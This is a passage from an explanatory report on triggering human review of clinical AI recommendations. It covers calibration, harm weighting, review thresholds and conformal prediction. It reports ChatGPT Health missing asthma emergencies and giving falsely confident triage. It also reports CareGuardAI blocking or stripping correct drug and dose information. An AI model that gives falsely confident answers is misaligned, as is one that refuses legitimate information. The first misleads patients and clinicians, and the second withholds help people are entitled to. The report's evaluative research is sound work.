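A clinic can still make a limited claim, such as "of the last 500 renewals with this score in this clinic, about 90 per cent were right". The claim is more useful if it states the group and its size. It can also help the clinic decide what to review, since reviewing the groups of renewals with the highest error rates will catch more errors for the same effort, whatever the true probability is for each patient.

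Calibration is less reliable for a patient who resembles few past cases. Toma and Yusupov suggest a separate program that compares each new patient with the training population and alerts the clinician to unusual features or combinations. That would help with a rare combination of drugs, but it would not detect a missing creatinine result in an otherwise ordinary record.

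## Scoring the harm a wrong recommendation could do

A confidence score treats a wrong skin cream and a wrong dose of a blood thinner as equally bad. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a mild skin cream and a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about an apixaban dose. A clinic that reviews everything with a confidence below 0.95 will check the cream and let the apixaban through. If a mistake with the cream has a harm weight of 1 and a mistake with the apixaban has a weight of 100, the order reverses:

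cream: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1

apixaban: 0.01 × 100 = 1

Each product is the expected, or average, harm per recommendation, measured in units of one cream mistake. The ranking depends on the weights. If the apixaban mistake had a weight of 3, it would score 0.03 and the cream would rank first again.

### The risk model for medical devices

Device manufacturers already combine the probability of harm with its severity. The international standard for this, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), covers software that counts as a medical device. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the risks, compare them with their own criteria for acceptable risk and then control them, but it sets no acceptable level. It also excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure, so a developer who scores individual recommendations this way is adapting the method to a new purpose.

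The official guidance, reissued in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), suggests splitting the probability of harm in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that a hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the chance that the situation leads to harm. For apixaban, P₁ could be the chance that a patient takes too high a dose, and P₂ the chance that the extra drug causes a serious bleed. With invented figures of 1 per cent for P₁ and 2 per cent for P₂, one renewal in 5,000 would lead to such a bleed. The agent's confidence is relevant only to P₁. A patient with a previous brain haemorrhage has a higher P₂, however sure the agent is of the dose.

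Under the guidance, severity levels should also exclude probability. The weight of 100 for a wrong apixaban dose breaks that rule, because it averages over the few patients who bleed and the many who come to no harm. It works as a rough weight, but a developer who multiplied it by P₂ would count the same probability twice.

The guidance recommends judging a risk by severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability, and gives software failure as an example. A clinic that followed this principle and had no calibration data for its agent would review every apixaban renewal.

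### Why multiplying levels from 1 to 5 goes wrong

The guidance offers five example levels for severity and five for probability. The table numbers them from 1 to 5.

| Level | Severity | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Death | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| 4 | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Injury that needs medical or surgical treatment | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
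| 2 | Temporary injury that needs no treatment | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | Less than 1 in a million |

Multiplying the severity score by the probability score can rank harms in the wrong order. A death with a probability of 1 in 2 million scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a treatable injury with a probability of 1 in 200,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6. If the clinic considers each severity level ten times as bad as the one below, the death is 100 times as bad as the injury and a tenth as likely, so its expected harm is ten times as large despite its lower score.

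The labels are ordinal, so they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. Numbering them from 0 to 4 would be just as valid, and the improbable death would then score 0. The guidance avoids this problem by placing each risk on a grid of severity and probability and leaving the manufacturer to compare it with the acceptance criteria. A clinic could decide, for example, that every cell in the "death" column needs a review.

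The example bands also suit clinical agents poorly, because a 1 per cent chance of harm and a 30 per cent chance both fall in the top band. The guidance lets manufacturers define their own bands, and developers of clinical agents would need to do so.

### CareGuardAI's two grades

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog et al., 2026) describes a system that answers patients' questions and gives each answer two separate grades. A small model first sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If information is missing, it can ask the patient multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under instructions for that category, such as not to name drugs or doses.

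Two agents, both running Llama 3.1 8B, grade the answer. One gives a clinical safety level from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (life-threatening). The other grades the risk of fabrication from 1 to 5, once for false facts and once for faulty reasoning, and reports the higher grade. If both agents give 2 or less, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it sends the answer back with feedback for rewriting, up to three times. If the answer still fails, the system blocks it and refers the patient to a professional.

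In one staged example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101 °F. The first answer names two drugs with doses and gets a 4 for both safety and fabrication. The rewrite advises the parent to consult a professional and explains that the right use of over-the-counter drugs depends on age and weight. It gets a 2 for safety and a 1 for fabrication.

The safety grade draws on ISO 14971 but has no separate term for probability, and it depends heavily on whether the answer contains a diagnosis or a drug recommendation. In another example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks about aspirin. GPT-4o-mini on its own tells her to consult her doctor, mentions that low doses may help women at risk of pre-eclampsia, and adds that regular or high doses are usually not advised. Nasarian and colleagues class this answer as prescribing, at level 4. CareGuardAI's answer refers her to an obstetrician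 and mentions risks in general, but omits the specific warning about higher doses. An agent that renews apixaban has to name a drug and a dose, so this grader would probably block much of its correct work.

The table shows the share of answers that met both limits.

| Test set | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
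| MedHallu | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

These results are partly circular, because the same grades determine both whether an answer is released and whether it counts as safe. The average safety grade was about 2.0 on all three sets, right at the limit, so a grader that was one level too lenient would have passed many answers it should have stopped. On MedHallu, which pairs true answers with fabricated ones, the fabrication grader had an AUROC of only 0.77, which is too low to establish that 99.5 per cent of answers were reliable.

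Most of the improvement seems to come from the instructions given before the answer is written. On PatientSafeBench, these instructions cut unsafe answers from 19.7 to 2.8 per cent before any grading. On MedHallu, removing the first model lowered the share of releasable answers to 39 per cent, while removing the safety grader lowered it only to 98 per cent. Nasarian and colleagues did not compare the system's grades with clinicians' grades, and they acknowledge that the system may be too cautious with low-risk questions.

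### How far model graders agree with clinicians

Other researchers have made that comparison, usually with kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models and a clinician graded 20 facts from clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral. The clinician matched the models' joint grade on 14 facts and differed by one level on the other six. Kappa was 0.63 when one-level differences counted as half agreement. But the models graded seven facts as critical, while the clinician graded only four, including three of those seven. A flag for critical facts would therefore have gone off nearly twice as often using the models' grades as using the clinician's.

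Passing an inappropriate answer is more dangerous than rejecting an appropriate one. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had models and clinicians judge whether 50 answers were appropriate. GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.26 with the stricter of two independent clinicians and passed 17 answers that this clinician had rejected. Requiring four models to agree before passing an answer roughly halved the number of these errors and raised the kappa to 0.56. The two clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, which limits how well any grader could match both.

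Graders agree more when the criteria are explicit. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a model that checked answers against a detailed list reached a kappa of 0.86 with the majority of three physicians. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found a similar pattern among three model graders, who agreed fairly well on the severity of problems with dosage wording (0.71 on a related measure) but hardly at all on high-alert medication (0.19), drugs that are especially dangerous when misused. It is therefore safer to take a severity grade for apixaban from a list that pharmacists have approved than from a model's judgement of each case.

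### MedBayes-Lite measures severity but does not act on it

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, present a "risk-aware" layer for clinical models. It runs the model 15 times with random parts of the network switched off, averages the predictions and rescales them. It then computes

confidence = 1 − H(p) / log K

where H(p) is the entropy of the averaged prediction and K is the number of options. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two apixaban doses, the score is 0.53, so it isn't the chance of being right. The system defers to a clinician if the score is below a fixed threshold.

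Severity plays no part in that decision. Like HetMedAgent, the layer would apply the same threshold to a skin cream and a blood thinner. Severity enters only when the researchers evaluate the results. Keyword rules assign each question a weight from 1 for routine facts to 3 for drugs, diagnoses, treatments and emergencies, and these weights feed a severity-weighted version of expected calibration error:

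Clinical Uncertainty Score = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy − confidence| × severity weight

Hossain and colleagues also count harmful overconfident errors, which are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and a severity weight of at least 2.5. On one set of exam questions, the layer cut these from 5.6 to 0.3 per cent, mainly by making the model answer fewer questions. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of questions it answered fell from 54 to 10 per cent. On a second exam, which the model had not been trained for, harmful errors fell from 21.3 to 0.2 per cent, but the model answered only 2.6 per cent of the questions and got just over half of those right. The layer did not make the model better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

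Confidence would also be a poor safeguard for the apixaban patient. When the researchers deleted a laboratory value from the questions, average confidence fell by only 0.006, and when they changed a number, it stayed practically the same.

### How often chatbots miss emergencies

A missed emergency is a severe error that a confidence score should flag. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, such as the patient's race or whether relatives played down the symptoms. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

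The tool chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses (52 per cent) to clear emergencies. The responses came from four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In some explanations, the tool noted rising carbon dioxide as an early warning and then gave reasons to discount it. In a separate test with textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it missed no emergencies in 128 responses.

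The 52 per cent figure is fragile. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six other models. The miss rate was 17 per cent with the original prompt, 21 per cent when a patient-style message required a one-letter answer, and 50 per cent when the models replied freely. Every miss in the free replies was advice to get care the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Whether that error is dangerous depends on how soon the patient needs care.

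*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate in a broader test of psychiatric cases. Each chatbot received 112 cases at four levels of urgency, with all the relevant facts for each case in one message. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent, as less urgent than they were (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9). Of all their wrong answers, 97 per cent were too urgent.

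The chatbots also stated their confidence. It was "high" for all 23 missed emergencies, so a flag for low confidence would have caught none of them. Across all the ratings, confidence was "high" for 95.6 per cent.

Real users leave out information, which makes triage harder. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that unfolded in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models asked in only 33.5 per cent of replies, even with a prompt to be safe and brief.

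### Rules that flag whatever the score

A fixed rule sends a case to a person whenever it contains a particular fact or action. A clinic could set rules for chest pain, suicidal thoughts, drugs on a named list, and actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. A rule for apixaban would send the case of the patient who has just started ritonavir to a person, even if the agent is 99 per cent sure of the wrong dose. Staff can also read and test these rules.

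Rules are most reliable when they check structured data, such as the drug code in an order. In free text, a search for "chest pain" would miss a patient who describes an elephant sitting on their ribs and would flag one who writes "no chest pain". Also, no list covers every danger. The asthma cases that ChatGPT Health missed were emergencies because of how the attacks were developing, which a keyword can't represent.

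A safeguard that looks like a fixed rule may work inconsistently. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. A developer can find this kind of fault by adding irrelevant details to a case and checking whether the flag still appears.

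The absence of a trigger should not count as reassurance either. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that when chatbots missed emergencies, they often identified severe deterioration but recommended a slower response because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. A rule should therefore be able to raise a case's urgency but not lower it.

Even when a trigger works, the response that follows may be incomplete. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, three chatbots gave a complete crisis response in 12, 8 and 4 of 30 cases. A safety rule that never fires is also weak evidence of safety. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, no stops among 98 patients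 is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3 per cent.

### Who decides how bad a harm is

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer chooses the severity levels and the criteria for acceptable risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance adds that the policy behind those criteria should consider known stakeholder concerns, so patients and clinicians can influence the policy but don't decide it. A supplier that fears lawsuits has reason to give harmful advice a high weight and unhelpful refusals little or none. CareGuardAI's grades have no level for the harm of withholding useful information.

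Clinicians asked to score the harm would not all give the same answer. When 50 clinicians rated the urgency of the psychiatric cases, two who saw the same case agreed 63 per cent of the time (kappa 0.50).

Patients may also weigh the same outcomes differently from their clinicians. Suppose that too high a dose of apixaban causes two extra serious bleeds per 100 patients, and too low a dose causes one extra stroke (invented figures). If a bleed and a stroke count equally, the high dose is the worse mistake, by 2 to 1. If a stroke counts four times as much, the low dose is worse, by 4 to 2. A patient who dreads disability after a stroke might choose the second weighting, while a clinician who would feel responsible for a bleed caused by their own prescription might lean towards the first. The weighting therefore determines which draft prescription is more urgent to check.

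A clinic could start with published default weights and record a patient's own preference where the choice of weights matters. It can find those cases by halving and doubling each weight and seeing which flags change. Hossain and colleagues describe their severity weights as a modelling choice. A clinic that buys a risk score should ask to see its weights.

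## Setting the threshold for a flag

A clinic has to choose the cut-off score that triggers a flag. It can set the cut-off by weighing the burden of reviews against the harm from errors, by counting the cases its staff have time to check, or by choosing an error rate it wants to guarantee. These methods can produce very different cut-offs for the same agent.

### The cost of a review and the harm of an error

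Suppose a recommendation has a probability p of being wrong. A wrong recommendation that goes through does harm H, a review costs C, and reviewers catch a share r of the errors they see. Without a flag, the expected loss is pH. With a flag, the clinic pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is C + (1 − r)pH. The flag is worth raising when

C + (1 − r)pH < pH

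which simplifies to

p > C / (rH)

Suppose a wrong apixaban dose is 50 times as bad as the burden of one review, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors. The cut-off for review is then an error probability of 1 / (0.8 × 50), or 2.5 per cent, so the clinic should flag every apixaban renewal with a calibrated confidence below 0.975. If a wrong skin moisturiser is only as bad as the burden of one review, the cut-off is 125 per cent, so review is never worthwhile. A single cut-off for everything an agent recommends is therefore hard to justify.

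The cut-off depends heavily on its inputs, which are all rough. Doubling H halves it to 1.25 per cent. If instead reviewers are rushed and catch only 40 per cent of errors, it rises to 5 per cent. C also has to include the harm of waiting. If the risk of missed doses raises C from 1 to 3, the cut-off becomes 7.5 per cent, and renewals with a 5 per cent chance of error go out unchecked. Giving patients a few days' supply of their current dose removes most of that harm, so the clinic can keep the lower cut-off.

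*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes an earlier form of this rule, Chow's reject rule, which withholds an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. For apixaban, that threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent. The clinic's cut-off is slightly higher because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, which makes a review less valuable.

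Doctors use similar reasoning to decide on treatment. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer recommend treating a patient when

probability of disease > harm / (harm + benefit)

Here "harm" is the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease, and "benefit" is the net benefit of treating someone who does. For a flag, a wrong recommendation corresponds to the disease and a review to the treatment. Reviewing a correct recommendation has a net harm of 1 unit. Reviewing a wrong one has an average net benefit of 0.8 × 50 − 1 = 39 units, so the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 39), again 2.5 per cent.

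Pauker and Kassirer also consider the option of a diagnostic test, which leads to two cut-offs. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower cut-off, tests before deciding on treatment between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. An agent could similarly proceed when the risk of error is very low, look up a missing fact when it is moderate, and hand the case to a clinician when it is high.

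### When most flags are false alarms

If 2 per cent of an agent's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, a threshold that gives 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity will flag 160 of the 200 errors and 980 correct recommendations. Only 14 per cent of the 1,140 flags mark actual errors.

That sounds poor, but it may still be worth having. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, measures the value of a flag by its net benefit:

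net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

TP is the number of justified flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of cases and p_t the cut-off. The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as justified flags. At a cut-off of 2.5 per cent, one justified flag is worth 39 false alarms, so

net benefit = 0.016 − 0.098 × 0.0256 ≈ 0.0135

This is equivalent to flagging 135 errors per 10,000 recommendations with no false alarms. Flagging everything has a net benefit of −0.005, which is worse than the 0 from flagging nothing. A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of cut-offs, because people disagree about how bad an error is. For this flag, the net benefit stays positive until the cut-off reaches 14 per cent, which is the share of flags that are justified.

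A clinic that wants half its flags to be justified is therefore applying a much stricter standard than these costs support. It might have good reasons, such as a fear that reviewers will stop reading flags carefully, but it should then include that effect in r.

### What overconfidence does to the cut-off

The cost rule only works with accurate probabilities of error. If an agent's stated error risks are a fifth of the real ones, a cut-off of 2.5 per cent flags only recommendations with a real risk above 12.5 per cent. A renewal with a real error risk of 10 per cent would go through unflagged, with an expected loss of 5 units instead of 2 with a review.

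Mariya (2026) reports an extreme example of overconfidence in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 2,816 English medical exam questions and gave a probability above 0.99 to 68.9 per cent of its answers. Only 65.6 per cent of those answers were right, yet a clinic that flagged everything below 0.975 would have flagged none of them.

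Temperature scaling brought the probabilities much closer to the error rates, and their average in the most confident group fell to 0.83. Under the 2.5 per cent rule, the clinic would then review almost every answer. A model that gets 44 per cent of the questions wrong needs that much review, but the original scores did not show this need.

Developers can also skip the probabilities and find the score at which the error rate in past cases reaches 2.5 per cent, if those cases include enough errors to measure the rate.

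### As many flags as staff can review

Many clinics start with the time their staff have for reviewing flags. At five minutes each, the 1,140 flags in the example would take 95 hours to review. If staff have 40 hours, they can review 480 cases, so the clinic ranks all the recommendations by risk and flags the top 4.8 per cent.

This method needs only a score that ranks cases well, so calibration doesn't matter. When the possible harms differ, the clinic should rank by expected harm instead of by the probability of error. Otherwise, likely errors about skin creams will be flagged ahead of less likely but more harmful errors about apixaban. An agent that works in real time can't rank cases it hasn't seen yet, so it has to use the cut-off that would have flagged 4.8 per cent of recent cases. The number of flags will vary from day to day.

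The main weakness is that the number of flags doesn't depend on the number of errors. If a software update doubles the error rate, staff still review 480 cases and may notice only that more of them need correcting.

A risk-coverage curve, the kind of plot used to compare Jev with GPT-6 Sol, shows how the error rate among unflagged cases changes as the clinic reviews more cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a flag. Answering only when confident is called selective prediction. The table gives points on the curve for two models that Mariya tested on the same English questions. Jais is a model adapted for Arabic.

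| Coverage | Error rate, Qwen | Error rate, Jais | Wrong answers Qwen gives unflagged, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 63.1% | 43.9% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 61.5% | 30.9% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 59.0% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 55.1% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 44.8% | 2.0% |

Reviewing the answers a model is least confident in helps a lot with Qwen but very little with Jais, whose confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.73 for Qwen). This may be partly because Jais chose option C for 49 per cent of the questions, although C was right for only 22 per cent. Even Qwen gets almost one in ten of its most confident answers wrong, so staff who reviewed four fifths of its output would still be relying on a poor model for the rest.

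### Chest X-ray models that abstain finding by finding

An X-ray model's uncertainty can vary from one finding to another, so it makes sense to set a cut-off for each. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a *Scientific Reports* article about a model that does this. On one public image collection, the model withheld the 30 per cent of its predictions with the highest entropy. On the rest, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09. The balanced error rate fell by 25 to 36 per cent, which implies that it started at roughly a quarter.

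The model checks for four findings, and a radiologist still has to look at any image where it withholds a prediction on at least one of them. The share of images needing a radiologist would be 30 per cent if the withheld predictions all fell on the same images, and 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴) if they were independent across findings. The workload therefore depends on how much the withheld predictions overlap, which can't be worked out from the coverage figure alone.

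An earlier preprint, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025), is probably a previous version of the same work. It used the same type of neural network, the same entropy rule and the same three test collections. The X-ray findings were an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, in which material such as fluid or pus fills part of the lung.

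The preprint's rule was more lenient than the one Yesil describes because it rejected an image only if all four findings were uncertain. It would therefore keep an image with a confident prediction of no fluid around the lungs, even if the other three findings were uncertain.

The results were also less impressive, with rejection improving the AUROC in 8 of 12 combinations of finding and collection and worsening it in the other 4. The largest fall was for consolidation in the NIH collection, from 0.733 to 0.680, even though the rule had rejected 43 per cent of cases. An entropy rule can't remove confident mistakes, and with unfamiliar images these may make up a larger share of the cases left after rejection.

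Aperstein and colleagues also tried to limit the workload by choosing cut-offs on held-out images to reject no more than a set share, by default 25 per cent. In the tests, the share actually rejected ranged from 0.9 to 45.7 per cent. A cut-off that gives a manageable number of flags in one hospital may give far too many in another.

### A cautious threshold can look like better judgement

A system can miss fewer dangerous cases than doctors do simply because it raises more alarms. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two intensive care specialists at a Turkish hospital. The 216 patients had bled from a burst artery in the brain. About three in ten later developed delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply that can kill brain tissue. The model and the specialists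 rated each patient's risk as low, moderate or high three times, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5.

The measure of interest was false reassurance, the share of patients with the complication whom the assessor had rated as low risk.

| | GPT-5.5 | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance, range over the three points | 3.3–11.7% | 11.7–15.0% | 16.7–23.3% |
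| Share of all ratings that were "low" | 21.8% | about 40% | about 40% |
| "Low" ratings among patients without the complication | 30.5% | about 53% | about 53% |

GPT-5.5 missed fewer patients, but it also gave a moderate or high rating to about 70 per cent of those who never developed the complication, compared with about 47 per cent for the specialists. It was no better at distinguishing patients who developed the complication from those who didn't, with an AUROC of 0.703 to 0.747 compared with 0.712 to 0.764 for the specialists. Ay and colleagues therefore attribute the lower false reassurance to a more cautious threshold, which also leads to over-triage, meaning more monitoring and scans for patients who don't need them.

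The extra caution may be right for such a serious complication, but nobody at the hospital chose it. The prompt asked for a risk category, so the cut-off for "low" came from the model. The hospital would have more control if it asked for a probability and set the cut-off itself. The hospital could not use the model's confidence scores for this, because they averaged about 74 per cent for correct predictions and 73 per cent for wrong ones, and about a quarter of the high-confidence predictions were wrong.

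The study also shows that a default cut-off can hide a judgement about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. For one analysis, Ay and colleagues used the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, a common choice called the Youden index. This is equivalent to maximising net benefit with p_t set to the share of patients who have the condition. Here the share was 29.9 per cent, so a missed case counted only 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. For the apixaban renewals, where 2 per cent are wrong, the same default would count a missed wrong renewal 49 times as much as a false alarm.

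Decision curves gave a more useful comparison. GPT-5.5 had a positive net benefit at low to moderate cut-offs, and its curves largely overlapped with the specialists'. The patients came from one hospital. The study also left out those who died before day 5, so the result may not apply to the sickest patients.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

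1. Collect past cases with known answers that the developer has not used for training, for example 199 apixaban renewals.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the agent gave to the right answer from 1. The result is near 0 if the agent favoured the right answer and near 1 if it practically ruled it out.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of cases, α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 cases and an α of 0.1, k is 200 × 0.9 = 180. Suppose the 180th score is 0.85.
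4. For each new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of every option, and keep the options that score 0.85 or less. These are the options with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the agent assigns a probability of 0.70 to 5 mg of apixaban, 0.20 to 2.5 mg and 0.10 to stopping the drug, the set contains both doses. The agent should flag the case because it can't narrow the answer to one option. If the probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the set contains only 5 mg.

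The method works because, if the new patient is like the past ones, the score for the right answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when ranked with the 199 old scores. It therefore has a 180/200, or 90 per cent, chance of falling in the lowest 180 places. This holds even if the probabilities aren't calibrated. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", but "set coverage" is clearer because it avoids confusion with the share of cases handled without a flag, which is unrelated.

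In Mariya's experiments, set coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of its target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and scaling. But the sets were often too large to be useful. The table shows results for Qwen on the English questions, which have four options each.

| Target | Average options in a set | Sets with one option | Sets with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.85 | 41% | 4% |
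| 90% | 2.51 | 23% | 25% |
| 95% | 2.96 | 15% | 45% |

A set with all four options always includes the correct answer but doesn't narrow the choice. At the 90 per cent target, 55 per cent of Jais's sets contained all four options and only 1 per cent contained a single option. When a model is weak, meeting the guarantee requires larger, less informative sets.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to one-option sets on their own, which matter most if an agent acts on those and flags the rest. In the same test, 86.7 per cent of Qwen's one-option sets were right at the 90 per cent target, and 78.1 per cent on Arabic questions. The overall rate still reached 90 per cent because the larger sets contained the right answer more often. The method therefore doesn't support advertising an agent's unflagged answers as "90 per cent guaranteed".

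The cut-off also has to be found again for each model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the method to answers sampled repeatedly from a model. For the same 90 per cent target, it lists cut-offs of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80 for three models of similar size.

### Set size as a measure of ambiguity

The number of options in the set can serve as an ambiguity score. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four versions of medical exam questions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed by a language model, and one with both changes. Models with larger sets were generally less accurate and abstained more often, so set size gave some information about uncertainty.

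However, removing key details enlarged the sets much less than adding the option to abstain. This is a serious weakness for the apixaban case, where the missing creatinine should make the agent less certain. Some of the increase from the abstain option may also be mechanical, since having more options allows for larger sets. Larger models and step-by-step prompts helped little, and accurate models often failed to abstain.

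A large set may include options that clinicians would consider unreasonable. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. If the agent's set for apixaban contains "stop", that isn't evidence of equipoise.

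Most of this research uses exam questions with fixed options. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to clinical practice because it applies conformal prediction to a GPT model's predictions for critically ill patients. With a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the prediction set can contain one answer, both or neither. A clinician would need to see a flag when it contains both or neither.

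### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that old and new cases could be shuffled together without changing their statistical pattern. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how badly coverage can suffer when this assumption fails. It tested models of chronic kidney disease on a new patient population, and set coverage fell to between 22 and 25 per cent, against a target of 90. One model gave each patient a single answer, which made its output look decisive, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The paper recommends tracking set coverage to detect such shifts, but a clinic can only do that once it knows the right answers.

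The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 93 per cent of most patients but only 63 per cent of the tenth who take interacting drugs. Overall,

0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.90

so the clinic meets its target exactly. In the worst case, a group that makes up a tenth of patients could have no correct sets at all, if everyone else's were correct. For a group that makes up half, set coverage can't fall below 80 per cent.

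Such gaps are common in clinical data. In Mariya's tests, set coverage by subject ranged from 81 to 96 per cent on the English questions and from 78 to 96 per cent on the Arabic ones. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also found that coverage in hospital records met the target overall but fell below it for several clinically important groups.

The largest audit, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Set coverage was too low in 57 of the 68 combinations of high-risk group, forecasting model and target it checked. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for groups with high genetic risk or severe disease. It averaged zero for groups defined by age, sex, race or education, although some of these groups, such as the over-80s, also fell short.

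The natural remedy is a separate cut-off for each group, but a small group has too few past cases. For a 95 per cent target, the rank formula needs at least 19 cases. With five, the required rank doesn't exist, and using the highest score gives coverage of only 5/6, or 83 per cent. Zhong and colleagues found that separate cut-offs covered 67 per cent of forecasts for patients with low scores on a memory and thinking test, against a target of 95. Their fix borrows scores from other rounds of testing and never lets a group's range become narrower than the general one. It brought nearly all the groups back to the target but made the forecasts less precise, with ranges up to about twice as wide for patients with severe symptoms.

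A clinic could also calibrate separately for patients with a missing test result. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, did this for predictions of death in intensive care, using one cut-off for patients with a particular measurement on record and another for those without it. In six tests, this reduced the largest gap between actual and target set coverage by a median of 1.9 percentage points. Grouping patients by predicted risk usually worked better. When the researchers looked at each hospital separately, the improvement shrank for all three types of model and reversed for one, partly because shortfalls in some hospitals had cancelled out excesses in others. A hospital therefore needs to check the figures on its own patients.

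Even with similar patients, a clinic's true rate can fall below 90 per cent by chance, because that figure is an average over all the sets of 199 calibration cases the clinic might have collected. In about 95 out of 100 clinics, the true rate would lie between 85 and 94 per cent. With only 19 cases, one clinic in twenty would have a true rate below about 77 per cent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds on average for any number of cases, it may encourage clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

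### Putting a limit on a chosen harm

A clinic usually cares less about whether a set contains the right answer than about how many wrong doses reach patients. Conformal risk control extends the method to a loss of the clinic's choice, as long as stricter flagging never increases it. For each possible cut-off, the developer adds up the losses on past cases and keeps the least strict cut-off for which

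(total loss on past cases + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ target

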